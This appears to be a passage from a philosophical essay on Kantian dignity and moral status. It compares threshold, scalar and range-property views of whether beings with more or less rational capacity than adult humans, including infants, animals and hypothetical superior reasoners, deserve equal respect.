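# Whether respect for rational nature protects beings of far lesser rationality

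## What does Kant mean by rational nature, and whom does he leave out?

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), argued that every rational being exists as an end in itself, which means that it counts for its own sake and nobody may treat it merely as a means. Kerstein (2014), a critic of the view, writes in *Kantian dignity* that no philosophical account of dignity has more influence on current debate. Kant bases respect on the capacity to set ends for reasons and to govern oneself by moral law, which he calls "rational nature" and also, confusingly for a modern reader, "humanity". Healthy adults have this capacity, but newborn babies don't have it yet, some people with severe cognitive impairments never will, and most or perhaps all other animals seem to lack it. Philosophers still disagree about what the theory implies for these humans and animals.

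### The Formula of Humanity

Kant thinks of a moral command as a categorical imperative, one that binds you whatever you want. "Be honest if you want to keep your customers" binds only shopkeepers who care about keeping customers. The unconditional command "Be honest" needs some other support. Kant reasons that such a command could exist only if something had absolute worth, a worth that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. He then considers what could have it. The objects of our desires don't, because they lose their worth when the desire goes. The desires themselves don't either, and he adds that any rational being would wish to be free of them. That leaves beings whose existence depends on nature and not on our will. Those without reason have "only a relative worth as means, and are called things". He calls rational beings persons, and concludes that only they have absolute worth.

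The second strand of Kant's argument is that each of us necessarily thinks of his or her own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same rational ground. Korsgaard (2012) explains in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that when I pursue something just because I like it, I act as if my getting it were good absolutely, and not only good for me, and so I claim to be important. If I make that claim as a rational chooser, I have to grant it to other rational choosers. Kant calls this step a postulate and puts off its defence to the end of his book. From it he draws the Formula of Humanity, which tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

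Kant's formula forbids using people merely as means, so a passenger who uses a bus driver as a means does nothing wrong. Kant's example of wrongdoing is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. The lender cannot share the borrower's end, because the transaction works only if the lender is deceived. The formula also requires me to make other people's ends my own as far as possible, so I have some duty to help them.

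A few pages later Kant divides worth into price and dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, and wit and a lively imagination have an "affective" price because we enjoy them. Kant attributes dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. He grounds this dignity in autonomy, meaning that a rational being gives itself the moral law rather than taking it from outside.

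Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, takes dignity to be a status that existing persons have and that others must respect, rather than an enormous value. He reasons that values are things to promote, and that we can trade what we promote. If persons had value in that sense, we could justify using one person merely as a means in order to stop two others from being used that way. Bader borrows a remark from Robert Nozick that Kant would then have told us to minimise the use of humanity as a means, which he didn't. Treating dignity as a status fits the talk of "no equivalent" rather well. It also affects how we compare beings, since a status need not lend itself to ranking as amounts of value do.

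Contemporary philosophers discuss this as a question of moral status, but they use the term in different ways. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, follows Allen Buchanan in separating moral standing from moral status. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Moral status is comparative, so of two beings with standing, one may count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses "moral status" for both ideas and calls the highest degree full moral status. A being with full status has a very strong claim not to be killed or experimented on, even to save several others. A rabbit might have standing without having a claim that strong. Kant does not separate the two ideas, because he recognises only one status. He regards a being without it as a thing. He accepts that we have duties about how we treat animals,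 but he thinks we owe those duties to ourselves.

### Reason is not cleverness

Kant does not use "humanity" as a biological term. Thorpe, in *Kant, Guyer, and Tomasello on the Capacity to Recognize the Humanity*, points out that Kant was open to the possibility of rational beings on other planets. Such beings would presumably deserve respect even though they don't belong to our species. By the same logic, some members of our species may not be "human" in Kant's sense.

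For Kant, rationality is a normative capacity, meaning that it concerns what we ought to think and do. Korsgaard says it is "not the same thing as intelligence". A rational being can ask whether its reasons for believing or doing something are good ones. Suppose someone is furious with a colleague and about to send a cruel message. To choose rationally, they have to resist the impulse, see that there are other options, apply some standard to them, work out what follows from that standard and imagine how each option would turn out. Kahn, in *The problem of the Kantian line*, breaks the capacity down in much the same way, into self-control, understanding, value, instrumental reason and imagination. Even if they send the message, they are a rational being because they could have asked whether anger was a good enough reason. A crow that works out how to get food from a tube shows intelligence,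 perhaps a good deal of it, but as far as anyone knows it doesn't ask whether hunger is a good reason to eat.

Kant has no great reverence for intelligence as such. The *Groundwork*, titled *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* in an older English translation, opens by listing intelligence, wit and judgement among the gifts that can turn out "extremely bad and mischievous" without a good will. But more intelligent beings are better at understanding their options and imagining consequences, and a being with too little intelligence can't do either. So on this account, a being needs some intelligence to have what earns it respect, even though the intelligence itself doesn't earn it.

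### Three readings of "humanity"

Commentators disagree about which feature of rational beings Kant has in mind, and Thorpe sorts them into three broad camps. Korsgaard and Allen Wood identify humanity with the capacity to set ends, that is, to decide for oneself what to pursue. Wood adds the ability to compare one's ends and organise them into a system. They can cite a late work, *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant says that the capacity to set an end characterises humanity. This reading would exclude newborns, people whose impairments prevent them from choosing ends for reasons, and probably all other animals. Kumar (2021), in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity*, reports the usual objection that people set all sorts of ends that have nothing to do with morality, while Kant rests dignity on morality alone.

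That complaint favours a more demanding reading, on which humanity includes the capacity for morality. John Rawls and Thomas Hill hold versions of it, and the *Groundwork* passage on dignity supports them, since Kant there speaks of humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality". This reading excludes everyone who lacks the capacity to set ends, and possibly also psychopaths, if some people plan perfectly well but cannot treat a moral consideration as a reason. Thorpe defends a version that is more generous towards small children, because it requires a capacity for relations of mutual respect but not moral reasoning in words. Thorpe connects this capacity with the shared cooperative activities that developmental psychologists see emerging between six months and two years of age. Some babies who can't yet talk would then count as having humanity, though newborns would still seem to be excluded.

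Richard Dean goes further and holds that the end in itself is a good will, the will of someone actually committed to morality. In *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, Dean starts from two of Kant's claims. One is that nothing except a good will is good without qualification, and the other is that humanity alone exists as an end in itself. Dean argues that an end in itself has value for every agent, whatever that agent wants, so it must have value in all circumstances, which is what being good without qualification means. Humanity and the good will must therefore be the same thing. Dean also finds it odd to place full value on an unrealised capacity, because then nobody would have a reason to realise it. Dean's reading would exclude infants, animals, and every able and intelligent adult who puts self-interest before duty.

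Dean equates humanity with the good will, and knows this is hard to accept. In a 2006 book, Dean argues that we can never be sure somebody lacks a good will, so we should presume one, much as a court presumes innocence, and that even a vicious person has the ingredients of a good will. Frierson, in *The Value of Humanity in Kant's Moral Theory*, a review of that book, answers that Kant thinks we can reliably recognise some people as evil. Frierson also objects to the idea that we should respect a bad person's harmless wishes only because doing so might improve the person. Bader instead challenges the argument about value. If goodness belongs to what we should bring about, and dignity is a status of beings who already exist, then Kant can attribute goodness to the good will and dignity to humanity without contradiction, and without equating the two.

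Kant's texts probably best support reading rational nature as the capacity for morality. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Kumar notes that Kant ascribes dignity to morality itself as well as to beings capable of it, and Dean concedes that Kant is not always consistent. But the choice between readings matters less than one might hope for those at the margins, because newborns and the most severely impaired people lack rational nature on all three. Oliver Sensen's alternative, which Kumar also discusses, is that humans have dignity only because the moral law demands respect for them. This doesn't obviously help either, since the law demands respect for "humanity", and we would still have to ask who has it.

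### The problem of the Kantian line

Kerstein concludes that if any human beings lack rational nature, they lack dignity. Kahn calls the general difficulty the problem of the Kantian line, after the boundary between beings with rational nature and beings without it. Most of us have a strong intuition that small children, dogs and cats have moral standing (Kahn also lists trees), and that some of them may matter as much as beings with rational nature, or more. But Kant's theory, on its face, implies that they have no inner worth and that we have no genuine duties to them.

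A Kantian can find plenty of reasons not to hurt a baby. The parents would suffer, the baby will grow up, and cruelty may make us crueller to other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that reasons of this kind may be good ones, but they are not reasons for the sake of the being in question. They therefore don't establish a duty to the baby itself.

Kahn points out, as other discussions do not, that beings outside the line are not subject to the moral law either. If the line excluded everyone under eighteen, adults who used children for target practice would do nothing morally wrong, and neither would children who used adults. Kahn calls the first a problem of value and the second a problem of moral responsibility. The problem of responsibility is more serious for ten-year-olds than for newborns, whom nobody blames for anything, so the problem of value is the one that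 needs an answer for the beings most clearly outside the line.

Sympathetic readers of Kant have not denied that he leaves out some human beings. Wood, in a passage that Kahn quotes, accepts that small children and people with severe mental impairments lack "humanity" in the technical sense and so are not persons, then looks for another reason to respect them. Kahn keeps Kant's boundary and tries to show that the theory is defensible despite it.

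Rawls's theory, justice as fairness, describes citizens as free and equal because they have two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. In a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* that Kahn reproduces, Rawls takes it as obvious that we have a duty towards all human beings, "however severely handicapped". He is unsure only how much the duty weighs against other basic claims. He says we must see whether the theory can provide guidance for these cases and, if it can't, "whether it must be rejected rather than supplemented by some other conception". Rawls doesn't say that the theory fails, but he is surer of the duty than of the theory. He could hope to supplement a theory of justice with another conception. Kant has less room for that, because he offers the Formula of Humanity as a version of the one principle from which all duties come.

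Kant's division into persons and things makes the difficulty unusually easy to see, but other accounts of moral status share it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common sense gives full moral status to infants and to people with cognitive impairments, leaving aside those incapable of consciousness, but denies it to most animals. The entry surveys the existing accounts of what grounds moral status and finds none that fully justifies this pattern.

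### Looking down and looking up

All these cases compare adults with developed reason to beings with less of it or none. We can also compare ourselves to a superior reasoner, a being whose rational capacities exceed ours roughly as ours exceed those of animals. It could be an enhanced human, an artificial mind or one of Kant's extraterrestrials. Such a being might have to treat us as ends in ourselves, or it might be entitled to regard us as Kant regarded sheep.

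A newborn lacks the capacity to assess reasons, but a human adult facing a superior reasoner still has it and still sets ends and acts on moral principle, however clumsily by the superior's standards. Kerstein takes Kant to hold that a being with the relevant capacities has rational nature however well or badly developed they are. If that is right, we lose nothing by being less rational than a superior reasoner. Buchanan similarly thinks that greater powers of reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being. Agar disagrees, and suspects that there are statuses above ours whose grounds we can't describe because we lack the relevant capacities. Among reference works, *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats full status as the top, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the word "full" but leaves open whether anything lies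 above it. Much depends on whether rational nature is something a being simply has or something that counts for more the more of it there is, and the Formula of Humanity alone doesn't settle this.

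## Does a being with more reason have more dignity?

Some adults reason better than others, and a superior reasoner would outdo us all. On a threshold view, every being with enough rational capacity has the same moral status, however far its capacity exceeds the threshold. On a scalar view, status rises with the capacity. Most people seem to apply a threshold to human adults and a scale to animals, and this combination is hard to justify. They think it worse to hurt a chimpanzee than a mouse, but no worse to hurt a clever person than a slow one.

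### Threshold, scalar and mixed views

Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, describes all views of this kind by placing every possible degree of the relevant capacity on a line and cutting the line into one or more ranges. In a scalar range, a being with more of the capacity has a higher status, while in a non-scalar range, all beings have equal status. A purely scalar view has a single scalar range. A threshold view has at least one cut, and crossing it brings a significant jump in status.

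A view can give equal moral status to beings in one range and graded status to beings in another. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* calls a view "hybrid" if it treats all persons as equal but grades the status of everything below them, perhaps by how sentient it is. A view can also grade status on both sides of the threshold. The article's example is a racist or sexist view that puts every human above every animal and then ranks the humans.

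Suppose we could measure rational capacity in points, and a being needs 10 points to be a person. Ann has 12 points, Ben has 40 and a superior reasoner has 10,000. A dog has 4, which is below the threshold.

| View | Dog (4) | Ann (12) | Ben (40) | Superior reasoner (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no status below it | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Graded below the line, equal above it | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
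| Simple scale | 4 | 12 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Scale that levels off | 29 | 55 | 80 | 99.9 |
| Two tiers, graded within each | 4 | 112 | 140 | 10,100 |
| Several equal tiers, with another line at 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The figures for the scale that levels off come from the formula 100c/(c + 10), where c is capacity, but any curve that rises towards a ceiling would show much the same pattern.

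Suppose that status multiplies the weight of a being's interests. On the simple scale, one headache of the superior reasoner's would then outweigh equally bad headaches in 250 people like Ben or about 830 people like Ann, and Ben's headache would count for more than three of Ann's. On the scale that levels off, the superior reasoner's interests count for only 25% more than Ben's, but Ben's still count for nearly 50% more than Ann's. The gap in status between the two humans is also larger than the gap between Ben and the superior reasoner. So a curve like this may reassure someone who worries about superior beings, but it doesn't give humans equal status.

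Timmer distinguishes two things that "higher status" could mean. We might have weightier reasons to protect a being's rights and interests, or the being might have different rights and interests. Greater weight can work in three ways. The higher being's claims might always take priority, they might take priority unless the lower being has much more at stake, or they might exclude the lower being's claims from consideration altogether. Kant's contrast between persons and things looks most like the third, because a person's usefulness to others isn't supposed to be weighed against their dignity.

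A being can also have different rights without having a higher status. Timmer tentatively suggests that only children have a right to unstructured time for play and only adults have a right to self-determination, though both may deserve equal protection. A superior reasoner might likewise have rights that would be of no use to us, and still not outrank us. If one being has more rights and another has weightier ones, there may be no single way to rank them.

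A stronger claim on a particular occasion does not show a higher status either. Timmer discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, in which a badly injured person has a stronger claim to medical help than a mildly injured person of the same moral status. Timmer's explanation is that both have an equal right to adequate help, but a serious injury takes more help to treat adequately. The question for a scalar view of persons is therefore narrow: if Ann and Ben have the same injury and there is only one dose of medicine, does Ben's better reasoning count in his favour?

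### Kant's answer

Kant would say that a being with more reason does not have more dignity. His contrast between price and dignity doesn't quite establish this by itself. It implies that one person can't replace another, but two things could both be beyond price and one could still be more exalted. *The Metaphysics of Morals* has better evidence (6:434–435 in the standard numbering). Kant writes there that a human being has a dignity by which he exacts respect from "all other rational beings in the world", and that he can measure himself against each of them and value himself "on a footing of equality with them". The comparison would therefore cover Kant's extraterrestrials too, however clever they were.

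In the same passage Kant admits that understanding, and even the ability to set ends, can give one person a higher value than another, but he classes this value as usefulness and so as a kind of price. Dignity belongs to the human being as a subject of morally practical reason, meaning reason by which we can know what we ought to do and be moved to do it. This comes close to answering the section's question directly, since it implies that more understanding may raise a being's price but does not change its dignity. The passage fits Kerstein's reading of rational nature as a threshold concept, but it is rather awkward for anyone who bases dignity on end-setting alone.

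In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) quotes an autobiographical note in which Kant recalls once believing that knowledge was the honour of humanity and despising the ignorant "rabble". Kant writes that "Rousseau set me straight" and that he came to honour people whether or not they were educated.

There is little doubt about what Kant held, but it's harder to say why differences in rational capacity shouldn't affect dignity. One possible explanation is Bader's view that humanity has dignity because it makes a being a member of the domain over which maxims must be universalisable. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and Kant asks whether everyone could act on it. A being is either part of that "everyone" or it isn't, so Ben isn't part of it more than Ann is.

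*Human Dignity as a Value* (Muders 2024) reports a similar argument from the philosopher Peter Schaber. Schaber argues that dignity must be an entitlement and not a value, because dignity is all or nothing, while the value of something, such as a life, can go up and down. Muders replies that the value of a life for the person living it differs from the value of the person, and only the value of the life need change with fortune. Whether the value of a person comes in degrees depends on what gives the person that value. If it is a capacity that a being either has or lacks, the value will also be all or nothing.

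Muders seems right that the label settles little. Calling dignity a status also settles little, since some statuses outrank others, as general outranks sergeant. Bader's account explains why membership has no degrees, but someone who favours a scalar view could accept that Ann and Ben are both members and still ask whether members with greater capacities should get more weight. To answer that, we have to look at the capacity itself.

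### Range properties and the Singer Problem

In section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), on the basis of equality, John Rawls thinks we owe equal justice to everyone with the two moral powers he ascribes to citizens. People have these powers to different degrees, but Rawls requires only that they have them to at least a certain minimum. He calls this a range property. Points inside a circle have different coordinates, but a point near the edge is inside the circle just as much as the centre is. Similarly, people who meet the minimum are equally within the range, even if their capacities differ.

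Ann and Ben really do share the property of being above 10, and they share it equally. But they also differ by 28 points, which is just as real, and we need to know why moral status should depend on the shared property and not the difference. We can answer the same question about driving licences. A nervous driver who barely passed the test may use the same roads as a rally champion because we license drivers to keep dangerous ones off the road, and both are safe enough. If we were choosing someone to drive in a rally, it would be silly to ignore differences in skill above the pass mark. Rawls needs a reason, comparable to road safety, why differences above the minimum shouldn't affect moral status.

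Arneson finds nothing of the kind in Rawls and calls the general difficulty the Singer Problem, after the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. We justify placing humans above other animals by their superior cognitive capacities, but those capacities also vary among humans. If Ann ranks above a dog because she has greater capacities, it's hard to see why Ben, whose capacities are greater than Ann's, doesn't rank above her. Arneson compares the Kantian view to a theory on which height determines moral status, taller is better, and everyone over six feet has full moral status. The theory is consistent, but it's unclear why extra height should stop mattering at six feet if taller is better.

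Where the line should go is a separate question, covered in the next section. The Singer Problem concerns differences above the line, so it would remain even if everyone agreed to set the line at 10. For this reason, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* calls it the variations objection, another common name for it. Replacing reason with a more emotional capacity, such as the ability to care for others, does not help much either. Floris (2023) points out in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* that people differ in that ability too.

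Some moral theories avoid the problem. David Gauthier derives morality from the constraints that self-interested agents would find it rational to accept, and such agents would probably treat others according to their power to help and harm. He doesn't claim that everyone has equal status, so he needn't explain it. Singer's solution is to give equal weight to comparable interests, whoever has them. On this view, if we must cause a toothache in a human child or a slightly worse one in a young rat, we should apparently spare the rat. Arneson adds that some inequality among humans may still result from differences in the quality of interests. If a child's interest in arithmetic counts for more than anything a rat can want, a genius may have richer interests that count for more than other people's. A Kantian can adopt neither approach, because Kantian theory holds both that persons are equal and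 that there is a great difference between persons and things.

Christiano (2014), in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: the status of persons depends on how much of certain traits they have, persons have those traits to different degrees, and persons have equal status. To keep the third claim, we must give up one of the first two.

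Even if humans differ too little in reason for the differences to matter, this is only luck, and a superior reasoner would end it. Einstein's lead over most people may look small beside the distance between any of them and a horse, and Ben's 28-point lead over Ann might be negligible, but a lead of 9,960 points over Ben would not be. Christiano adds that we have a clear idea of relevantly greater capacities, since tradition gives God and the angels a higher status than ours because of their reason.

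### Is there a capacity without degrees?

Kantians have a more principled way to deny the differences. Perhaps autonomy, which *The Social Nature of Kantian Dignity* describes as the ability to choose what morality requires, is something a being either has or lacks, like the ability to set ends. Ben may set more ambitious ends than Ann and follow subtler moral arguments. On this view, he is no freer to choose than she is, only better at the things that choosing well involves, such as arithmetic or foresight.

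Arneson answers by imagining a being of very little brain power that sets an end only once a decade, three times in its life, and each time the end is to have lunch. If the bare capacity to set ends has no degrees, this creature has it as fully as Ben. Most of us would hesitate to call it a person with the same rights as Ben. To explain why, we cite abilities that come in degrees, such as setting sensible ends at a reasonable pace and weighing complicated considerations. The example doesn't refute Kant outright, because the creature might lack any grasp of morality, but we get the same result if we imagine one with a barely perceptible conscience.

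Harry Frankfurt's account of persons has a similar problem. Frankfurt thinks persons differ from other agents by having second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them to act. A being either has these or doesn't. Arneson imagines a type of deer that, when in heat, feels a passing wish that its usual desire to graze would stop. The wish doesn't result from reflection or prompt any. It is a second-order volition, but it would be odd to give these deer a higher moral status than all other deer because of it. A feature that really has no degrees seems likely to be too trivial to justify such a large difference in moral status.

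A Kantian might argue that although people differ in their ability to work out what is right, everyone can equally try to do what they believe is right. Arneson doubts this too, because genes and upbringing make it easier for some people than for others to follow their conscience, and trying is itself a psychological capacity that we should expect to vary. Kant would reply that moral freedom is not a psychological capacity that we could measure. This may be the most faithful defence of his position, but it bases equality on something nobody can check. It would also leave us unable to say which beings have this freedom.

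### Refusing to look

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Ian Carter (2011) accepts that the capacities vary but argues that respect forbids us to act on the variation. To respect persons, he argues, we must treat them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. Once we know that Ann is above the minimum, we owe it to her not to look inside and grade her basic capacity to run her life. Suppose a state gave extra votes to citizens who did well in a test of practical judgement. Even if the test were perfectly accurate, Carter could object that the state had no business grading citizens in that way.

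Opacity respect, which requires us to avoid assessing certain capacities in people, may seem to forbid too much, because we constantly judge each other's abilities. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers this worry by separating two versions of the idea. On the first, only the state owes people opacity. On the second, individuals also owe it to each other, but only for basic capacities of agency, while the state must also avoid assessing some less basic ones. On either version, an employer could presumably test an applicant's book-keeping without insulting anyone.

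Opacity is different from doubt about our ability to measure rationality. One could argue for equal treatment because we are bad at judging other people's rationality, and biased as well. Arneson thinks this argument has some force in politics but doubts that it fully justifies equal treatment. Arneson admits to being without doubt less intelligent than many other people, but still expects to have as strong a right as they do to choose how to live. Carter's view can accommodate this, since it would apply even if we could measure rationality perfectly.

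Christiano has two objections to Carter's appeal to opacity. First, Carter lets us inspect people's capacities to see whether they reach the minimum, but no further. If a higher status might exist above the minimum, it seems we should be allowed to look for that as well. If no higher status is possible, that alone would make everyone above the minimum equal, and opacity isn't needed. Second, a duty not to look at people's relative status gives us at most a reason to treat them as if they were equal, even though they might not be.

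Carter's replies to critics in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021) bear on the second objection. Carter argues that a person's moral or political status is socially constructed, and that we should make it depend on the range property and not directly on the underlying capacities. If that is right, there is no hidden ranking for us to ignore when we treat people equally. Range properties are also common in social life, and we can have good reasons to attend only to them without denying that the underlying differences exist.

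Carter offers more than Rawls did, deriving equality from a claim about respect that one could find attractive on other grounds, since few people like others to assess whether they are fit to manage their own affairs. This seems a fairly good explanation of equality among citizens of a state. It is weaker as an account of basic moral status, because someone who thinks better reasoners deserve more respect will deny that respect requires opacity. And if we construct status, we need a reason to construct it this way for Ann and not for the dog. Carter has to answer that Ann is the right kind of agent, which again raises the question of why agency matters so much up to the minimum and so little above it.

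### Does more value always call for more of the response?

*The problem of equal moral status* (2022) identifies and rejects an assumption behind the Singer Problem, that if a valuable property calls for a certain response, every variation in the property is a reason to vary the response. This holds for some responses, such as admiration, since we reasonably admire better violinists more. It doesn't hold for honesty, because you owe an honest answer to anyone who can understand it, but you don't owe a more honest one to someone who understands it faster.

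Christiano's own account makes this idea more specific. Rational beings can recognise values as values. They can question their impulses and even the norms they live by, and sometimes they change them, as the history of science and moral ideas shows. Other mammals anticipate the future and follow something like norms, but as far as we can tell they don't criticise those norms. Christiano thinks this difference is a real discontinuity and a source of distinctive worth. The account gives a reason for drawing a line at all, which Rawls didn't provide. Christiano acknowledges that it doesn't yet show that differences above the line are irrelevant.

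The next step is more promising. A being that can run its own life by values it understands is not there merely for others to use. Applying this principle requires no comparison between persons. We see that Ann is such a being and conclude that nobody may use her merely as a means, and we reach the same conclusion about Ben in the same way. The prohibition has no degrees, so there is no weaker version that sometimes lets us use Ann merely as a means. Here the threshold view does explain why Ann and Ben are equally protected, because each separately meets the condition for this protection. The superior reasoner would get the same protection, with nothing extra.

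But the non-comparative principle doesn't tell us what to do when we can't protect everyone. Christiano imagines a lifeboat from which one of two people must go overboard. If the reason against using someone is stronger when they have greater rational capacity, we might have to push out the person with less capacity. So the strength of the prohibition might vary from person to person, even if the prohibition itself has no degrees. The principle doesn't rule this out, and the same difficulty arises when Ann and Ben both need the one dose of medicine.

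Christiano tries to defend equality with an argument from justice. We may not let one person do worse than another on arbitrary grounds, and only a difference in their worth could be a non-arbitrary ground. This supports equality if Ann and Ben have equal worth. But the Singer Problem puts their equal worth in doubt, so at this step Christiano assumes the equality that the argument needs.

That leaves Christiano with two options, neither fully satisfactory. We could accept that persons are equal in one respect, as beings nobody may merely use, and unequal in another. Or we could treat differences in reason above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which give nobody a higher rank and may call for some redistribution to those who have less. Christiano leans slightly towards the second option. One attraction is that the superior reasoner's 10,000 points would be enormous good luck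 and, if anything, a reason to favour Ann. But Christiano also thinks that God and the angels would presumably outrank us because of their reason. These views are consistent only if there is another threshold between us and the angels, which Christiano says would need further argument.

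## Is any threshold for being a person arbitrary?

Even if differences in rational capacity above the threshold don't matter, we still have to decide where to set it. In the example of Ann, Ben and the dog, a being needed 10 points of rational capacity to be a person. A being with 9.9 points would be almost indistinguishable from one with 10, yet on a threshold view it would have a much lower status, or none at all.

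In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer call this the arbitrariness objection. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The capacity that makes a being a person comes in degrees.
2. On a threshold view, enough of the capacity gives full status and too little does not.
3. So some degree of it is enough, while a very slightly lower degree is not.
4. Such a tiny difference in capacity can't justify a large difference in status.
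5. So the threshold is arbitrary, wherever we put it.

The objection would still apply if everyone agreed that rational nature was the right capacity. It also doesn't rely on the bad argument that a gradual change can't produce a real difference. Height is continuous, but some people are still tall. Tooley similarly argues in *Abortion and Infanticide* that opponents of abortion who ask for a cutoff want to know what morally relevant difference appears there. They are not inferring that destroying a zygote and destroying a baby are equally wrong just because one develops continuously into the other.

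### Is the line merely vague?

Many defenders of a threshold reply that it is vague but acceptably so. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, concedes that the concept of moral personality is likely to be especially vague, but warns against confusing this with the thesis that basic rights should vary with capacity. Christiano allows that we may not know exactly when we have crossed the threshold. Floris and Timmer attribute the same reply to Carter and to Buchanan, who accepts a "fuzzy lower boundary" because some cases are still uncontroversially above it.

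A threshold is arbitrary, on their definition, if we lack sufficient justification for putting it at one degree rather than another. It is vague if some degrees are clearly enough and others clearly aren't, but there is no fact about whether certain degrees in between are enough. Vagueness differs from ignorance, since we could know everything about a small child's mind and it might still be indeterminate whether the child was a person. For a voting age, 3 is clearly too low and 30 clearly too high, and we might narrow the doubtful range to between 16 and 21. We then pick 18 because the law needs a number. Someone who thinks personhood is like this can say that only the final choice within the doubtful range is arbitrary, and that we can make it less harmful by treating doubtful cases as persons.

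Floris and Timmer answer that the doubtful range has borders too. One being falls just inside it and gets the benefit of the doubt, while another with very slightly less capacity falls just outside and doesn't. Arneson had similarly argued that if we draw a "thick" line, with beings of indeterminate status inside it, we still need a reason for putting it where we do. Floris and Timmer say that without cutoff points the doubtful range would spread over the whole scale, but that doesn't follow. A man of two metres is definitely tall, even though there is no exact height at which people stop being borderline cases and become definitely tall.

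Their other answer is better. A vague rule is good enough for children who may play outside until dark, because little depends on the exact minute. Much more depends on whether we may sacrifice a being for the benefit of others. If two beings are nearly alike, we need a reason to treat one as inviolable and the other as available for use, and a vague boundary between them doesn't give us one. Rawls is right that vagueness doesn't make rights vary with capacity, but it doesn't show that they stay the same. He adds that withholding justice from people who might lack the capacity would be unwise, because the risk to just institutions would be too great. That seems a good reason to draw legal lines generously, but it leaves open what we owe to those people themselves.

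### Properties that a being has or lacks

Perhaps personhood depends on reasoning ability but doesn't itself come in degrees. Water can be more or less cold but freezes at a certain point, and students get a range of marks on a test but either pass or fail. Floris and Timmer reply that we can explain why the change happens where it does in both cases. Natural laws explain freezing, and people set the pass mark. No law of nature determines how much reasoning ability makes a being a person, and a convention might simply entrench prejudices about disability, age or species. This is also a problem for Carter's suggestion that we construct moral status ourselves, at least if the construction is supposed to determine who has it.

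A few properties may not depend on anything that comes in degrees. Being alive might be one, if it depends only on other properties that a thing either has or lacks. We would then have to decide which properties it requires, such as the ability to reproduce, and Floris and Timmer think the choice between slightly different lists would be arbitrary too. This part of their case is less convincing, because the original objection relied on differences too small to matter, and being able to reproduce is not a tiny difference.

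The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests instead that any autonomy at all gives a being some standing, and that more autonomy gives it stronger rights. No being can then fall just short of having enough. It is also sensible to exclude beings with no autonomy, because they make no choices that we could respect. Floris and Timmer object that autonomy depends on abilities such as understanding and remembering information, and that we have no theory of how much of each adds up to the first trace of it. This is probably not a serious problem for Kagan, since if the first trace of autonomy brings only a trace of status, it matters little exactly where autonomy begins. But his view gives up the equality of persons. To restore it, we would have to give full status for any trace of autonomy, and then Arneson's creature that decides to have lunch three times in its life would be Ben's equal.

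Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, concludes that moral equality needs a property that a being simply has or lacks, without any threshold, and tentatively suggests phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. But even consciousness may have no exact beginning. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, assumes that the capacity for consciousness develops sometime between the twentieth and twenty-eighth weeks of gestation, and doubts that it must begin at a precise number of connections between brain cells. A Kantian who accepted Ebert's suggestion would also have to abandon the Kantian line, because many animals are presumably conscious.

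### Making less depend on the line

Floris and Timmer accept that the threshold is arbitrary, but they think we need one anyway and propose that less should depend on it. On their "moderate discontinuity view", beings just above the threshold have at most a moderately higher status than beings just below it. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, this must be mainly because they are far from the threshold, not because it lies between them.

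They illustrate the view with a scale on which a mouse has 1 point of the relevant capacity, a dolphin 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10. The threshold is 5. The table uses made-up figures for the three moderate views.

| View | Mouse (1) | Dolphin (4) | Child (6) | Adult (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump, equal above the line | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Small jump, rising above the line | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
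| Small jump, equal above the line | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| No jump, equal above the line | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a "moderate" difference means that one being's interests count for at most twice as much as another's. Let D, C and A be the weights of the same interest in the dolphin, the child and the adult. The child and the dolphin are both close to the line, so C can be at most 2D. If persons are equal, A = C, so A can also be at most 2D. But people who think persons are far superior to animals want A to be much more than 2D. This is possible if the adult also outranks the child, as in the second row. If persons are equal, it requires the large jump in the first row, which the arbitrariness objection was meant to rule out.

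Floris and Timmer keep equality but give up superiority. They infer, for example, that entertainment or a modest medical improvement can't justify harming dolphins or great apes. In *Dignity Beyond the Human*, Perry (2023) goes further and gives equal dignity to every being whose experiences matter to it. Kant could accept neither position, because his division between persons and things is about the strongest possible claim of superiority.

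Comparing the threshold to the voting age is a weak way to defend a large jump at an arbitrary point, because a seventeen-year-old only has to wait a year to vote, while a dolphin will never become a person. A better criticism of the argument is that its conclusion is too broad. In the third row, all persons are equal, and an adult's interests still count for seven times as much as a mouse's. The argument therefore threatens only our superiority over animals close to the line, not over animals in general.

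The charge of arbitrariness also depends on there being beings close to the line on both sides. If every being had either fewer than 2 points or more than 9, a large difference in status between the two groups would not be arbitrary. Christiano sees a real discontinuity between persons and other mammals. This is plausible enough for adults, but children pass through the levels in between as they grow up.

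### An intermediate status

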